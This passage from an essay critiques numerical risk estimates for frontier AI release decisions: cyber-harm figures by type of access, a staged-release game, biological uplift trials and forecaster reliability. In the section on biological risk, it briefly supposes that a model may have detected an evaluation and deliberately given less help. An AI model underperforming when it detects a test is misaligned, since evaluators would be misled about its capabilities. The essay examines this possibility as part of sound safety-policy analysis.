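The ten pathways add up to $67.9 billion a year if anyone can use the model through an API, which lets other software send it requests. The researchers then adjust each pathway's figure by a multiplier for the type of access. The multiplier is 2 for open weights, which anyone can download and modify. If only trusted users have access, it ranges from 0.1% for low-skilled criminals, who would rarely pass an identity check, to 9% for governments, which could pose as legitimate customers.

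The table gives their estimates of added harm per year in billions of dollars. The last column shows how the estimates change if cybercrime without AI costs $100 billion or $1 trillion a year instead of $500 billion.

| Type of access | Central estimate | Range |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Open weights | 135.8 | 27.2 to 271.6 |
| Public API | 67.9 | 13.6 to 135.8 |
| Public API with safety filters | 39.3 | 7.9 to 78.7 |
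| Trusted users only | 0.32 | 0.06 to 0.63 |
| Inside the company only | under 0.01 | under 0.01 |

Anterola and colleagues compare these figures with $1 billion, the damage at which SB-53 treats an incident as catastrophic. Their estimated damage from public access far exceeds this threshold. They acknowledge that the comparison is loose, because the law refers to a single incident and their totals cover a year of mostly small crimes.

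The approval rule compares the harm from release with the benefits lost by refusing, which the model leaves out, so the rule would have a different threshold. If public access brought $100 billion a year in benefits that access for trusted users would not, the rule would favor public access despite the $67.9 billion in harm. A $1 billion threshold is right only if the lost benefits are worth about $1 billion.

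The model also omits attacks that defenders prevent with AI. About 73% of the $67.9 billion comes from phishing, fraud and other common crimes, where defensive software is probably most effective. Offsetting half of that share would reduce the total to $43.1 billion. Offsetting all of it would leave $18.25 billion, so public access would still be above the $1 billion line.

### How one assumption changes the result

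Anterola and colleagues describe their inputs as "author-calibrated priors for illustration". The $500 billion baseline comes from a separate study of cybercrime, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. The researchers chose the figures for the ten pathways to add up to this total, and the access multipliers have no published source. Anterola and colleagues therefore make a strong claim only about the public API, which exceeds the threshold even with the lowest baseline.

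The sensitivity table varies the baseline, which changes every estimate in proportion, but not the access multipliers, which determine the result for trusted users. For the criminal groups behind attacks on large companies, the multiplier is 0.9%. Raising it to 4.7% brings the harm from trusted access to $1 billion, and any higher value puts this option over the threshold. With the $1 trillion baseline, a multiplier of 1.9% is enough to reach $1 billion.

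An error of this size would be easy to make. Leaving aside leaks, each multiplier is the product of four numbers: how many attackers get access, how much of the model's capability they can use, how many requests they can make, and how often the developer fails to notice. If each number were a third too low, the multiplier would be too low by a factor of about five.

The model's measured capability has little effect on the estimated loss. A model that never completed the simulated network attack would still add an estimated $49.9 billion a year in losses through a public API, because the assumed help to phishers and fraudsters doesn't depend on that test. The estimate therefore does little to separate dangerous models from harmless ones. Like the forecaster who always states the base rate, it leads to the same decision about public access for every model.

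Anterola and colleagues also calculate the success rate of attacks on large companies by multiplying the chances of passing each stage, which gives 8.4% instead of 60%. They leave this sevenfold difference as an open question. The lower rate would reduce the total for the public API to $52.4 billion and the total for trusted users to about $0.18 billion, so neither option would exceed the threshold.

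For an actual cyber threshold, Anterola and colleagues propose a rule that doesn't use the dollar figures. Stronger safeguards would apply once the confidence interval for the model's rate of completing the simulated attack lies entirely above zero. With the type of interval they specify, this happens after a single success. A model that succeeds 5% of the time has a 60% chance of no successes in ten runs, but less than a 1% chance in 100 runs. Because the number of runs matters so much, they rightly want evaluators to fix it in advance, along with the computing budget.

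### Why there is no figure for biological risk

The same formula could apply to biological attacks, with deaths in place of dollars, but Anterola and colleagues decline to estimate its inputs. Researchers can check cybercrime estimates against breach reports and insurance claims, but sophisticated biological attacks are so rare that nobody has useful data on how many people attempt them, how often they succeed or how many people they kill. Experts can offer estimates, but there is no record of outcomes to check whether those estimates are calibrated.

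Current tests also cover the wrong stages of an attack. An attack requires several stages in a row, so its probability of success is the product of the probabilities at each stage. If would-be attackers already complete the planning stage half the time and a laboratory stage 1% of the time, perfect advice on planning can only double their overall chance of success, while help with the laboratory stage could raise it up to a hundredfold. Models already score near the maximum on many tests of planning knowledge, but few good tests measure whether they help with practical work.

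The direct evidence is mixed. Mouton, Lucas and Guest of the RAND Corporation found in 2024 that access to a language model did not significantly change the quality of attack plans. Anthropic ran trials in which experts wrote laboratory protocols with and without a model. Protocol scores were 1.82 times as high with Claude Opus 4 and 1.97 times as high with Opus 4.5, close to the company's warning level of 2. Opus 4.6, the next model, seemed slightly less helpful. Anthropic gave no confidence intervals, so the differences between models could be due to chance, or Opus 4.6 may have detected the test and given less help.

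Anterola and colleagues describe a possible future threshold. A panel of experts would estimate how much a model helps at each stage, with a range for each estimate, and a simulation would combine them. Safeguards would apply if the model's help with the hardest stages raised the overall chance of success by more than a set factor in the most pessimistic tenth of the simulations. This method would show how uncertain the experts were, but not whether their estimates were right.

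I think declining to give a number is the right decision here.

If no one can check a risk estimate, using it in the approval rule would only make the risk appear measured. A developer could choose an optimistic expert panel to lower the estimate as easily as a critic could choose a pessimistic one to raise it.

### Success rates estimated by a language model

Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *The Oracle's Gambit*, study when to release a model rather than whether to. In their game, a developer can give a new model to defenders first and to everyone else some weeks later. Defenders must find a software flaw, then write, test and ship a patch. Attackers must find the flaw and write a program that exploits it, or work backwards from the patch once it ships. Each attempt at a step takes a week and succeeds with a probability that depends on the model.

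Nobody can observe these probabilities directly, so the researchers had OpenAI's GPT-5.1 estimate them. It played the roles of five experts, including a malware analyst and a compliance officer, using the same benchmark results and system cards for each. For Claude Mythos Preview, the estimates averaged 31% for finding a flaw, 26% for writing an exploit, 31% for writing a patch and 37% for testing it.

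A step with a weekly success rate of κ takes 1/κ weeks on average. If both sides have Mythos, attackers who don't use the patch need 1/0.31 + 1/0.26, or about 7.1 weeks, while defenders need about 10.2 weeks, including one to ship the patch. If attackers have only the previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, their weekly success rates are 22% and 14%, and they need about 11.7 weeks. Releasing Mythos early to defenders therefore lets them ship the patch before attackers finish, on average, though users take another nine weeks to install it everywhere.

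In the main example, which involves two flaws, the developer does best by giving defenders the model 24 weeks early, which reduces the frequency of attacks from 0.34 to 0.27. To test the result, Landolt and colleagues drew 150 random sets of success rates for each of four past model releases. They based the draws on how much the five simulated experts disagreed. An early release to defenders was the best choice in 80% to 95% of the draws.

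This test can't detect an error that all five simulated experts share, which is a serious possibility because they are the same model given the same evidence. If the true success rate for testing a patch were 20% instead of 37%, defenders would need about 12.5 weeks, and attackers with the older model would again finish first on average. The random draws would rarely include a rate that low because the experts' estimates had a standard deviation of only 7 points.

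Other inputs also lack validation. Landolt and colleagues had no public data on what a delay costs a developer, so for their main example they picked a value from the range where a limited delay is best. They acknowledge that nobody has checked the conversion from rounds to weeks against a real release. They also assume that no attackers get access during the early release, while Anterola and colleagues assume that some would.

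The general conclusion is more believable than the 24-week figure, because giving one side better tools helps that side under a wide range of success rates, as long as the other side can't get them. There is also some practical support from Mozilla, which used early access to Mythos to find and fix 271 flaws in Firefox before the model's public release, about ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6.

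### The forecasters' record

People who estimate the risk from AI models have a short track record, and part of it is poor. The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and people with a history of accurate forecasts, reported in 2026 that recent benchmark results suggested the median expert was substantially underestimating AI progress. An agency that relies on such experts will probably learn about dangerous capabilities later than it expects.

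However, correct forecasts of capabilities would not be enough. Suppose two experts both correctly predict that a model will complete the simulated network attack in 60% of runs, but one thinks the model will increase attacks on large companies by 10% and the other thinks 1%. In the model by Anterola and colleagues, the first estimate implies $18 billion a year in harm from these attacks, and the second implies $1.8 billion. The test result can't show which estimate is right, because it doesn't measure how many criminals will use the model.

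Landolt and colleagues cite evidence that panels of language models can forecast almost as accurately as people. That evidence comes from questions with known answers, such as whether an event happened by a certain date. It gives some reason to consult language models, but it doesn't show that they can estimate an attacker's weekly success rate.

Panels of human experts have similar limits. Anterola and colleagues take the stage-by-stage probabilities for attacks on large companies from a 2025 study by Barrett and colleagues, which used both human and simulated experts. The human panel covered only one of nine scenarios, a ransomware attack on a small or medium-sized business. Even if people and language models agreed on that scenario, both sets of estimates would still be opinions. Neither Anterola and colleagues nor Landolt and colleagues compare an estimate of AI-enabled harm with actual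 harm.

A developer's own staff may know a model best, but they have an interest in its approval, so they face the same incentive problems as other self-interested forecasters.

### Should release decisions use numbers?

As a compromise, *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) recommends using risk estimates to help set capability thresholds, but not to decide directly whether to release a model. Anterola and colleagues follow this advice and present their calculation as a way to set and audit thresholds.

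A company can set a capability threshold before it has a finished model to sell, and outsiders can check a test result more easily than an estimate of future harm. But the threshold still depends on an uncertain estimate of that harm. If a company underestimates the harm from a capability by a factor of ten, it will set the threshold too high and will judge every model against the wrong threshold, even if its tests are accurate.

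Stelling and colleagues want developers to state the probability and severity of harm they will accept. Otherwise, outsiders have to infer a developer's risk tolerance from its safeguards, which is hard to do. A published number would also make it obvious when a developer relaxed its standards. Moving from a 1% limit to a 3% limit would clearly mean accepting three times the risk, whereas a change from "severe" to "significant" would leave the size of the difference unclear.

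This is a good argument for publishing the threshold, but a weaker one for thinking that the estimates can be checked. The cost of cybercrime without AI could be anywhere from $100 billion to $1 trillion a year, so even an extra $67.9 billion would be hard to detect. A developer that predicted $0.32 billion could be wrong by a factor of 100, and no one could prove it.

Ziosi and colleagues warn that numerical scores can hide uncertainty and create "a false sense of precision", especially when people use them to compare different kinds of risk. They point out that some harms, such as human rights violations, are hard to quantify, and that others, such as losing control of an AI system, have no relevant history. The estimate of $0.32 billion for trusted users is an example of false precision. It has two significant digits and is well below the approval threshold, but one unsourced multiplier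 is enough to put it above.

Replacing a probability with a rating of "low" leaves the uncertainty in place and makes the assumption behind the decision harder to find. The objection that numerical probabilities are falsely precise is therefore a better argument for ranges than for verbal ratings.

Developers could also publish the value at which their decision would change, as with the break-even base rate. Anterola and colleagues calculate that safeguards would have to cut exposure to about 1.5% of its level under public access to bring the expected harm below $1 billion. That figure depends on their other assumptions, but an auditor can check part of the argument by measuring, for example, how many false customers pass an identity check or how often misuse goes unnoticed. Some of the necessary data may not be public, and no existing body has the power to demand them from every developer.
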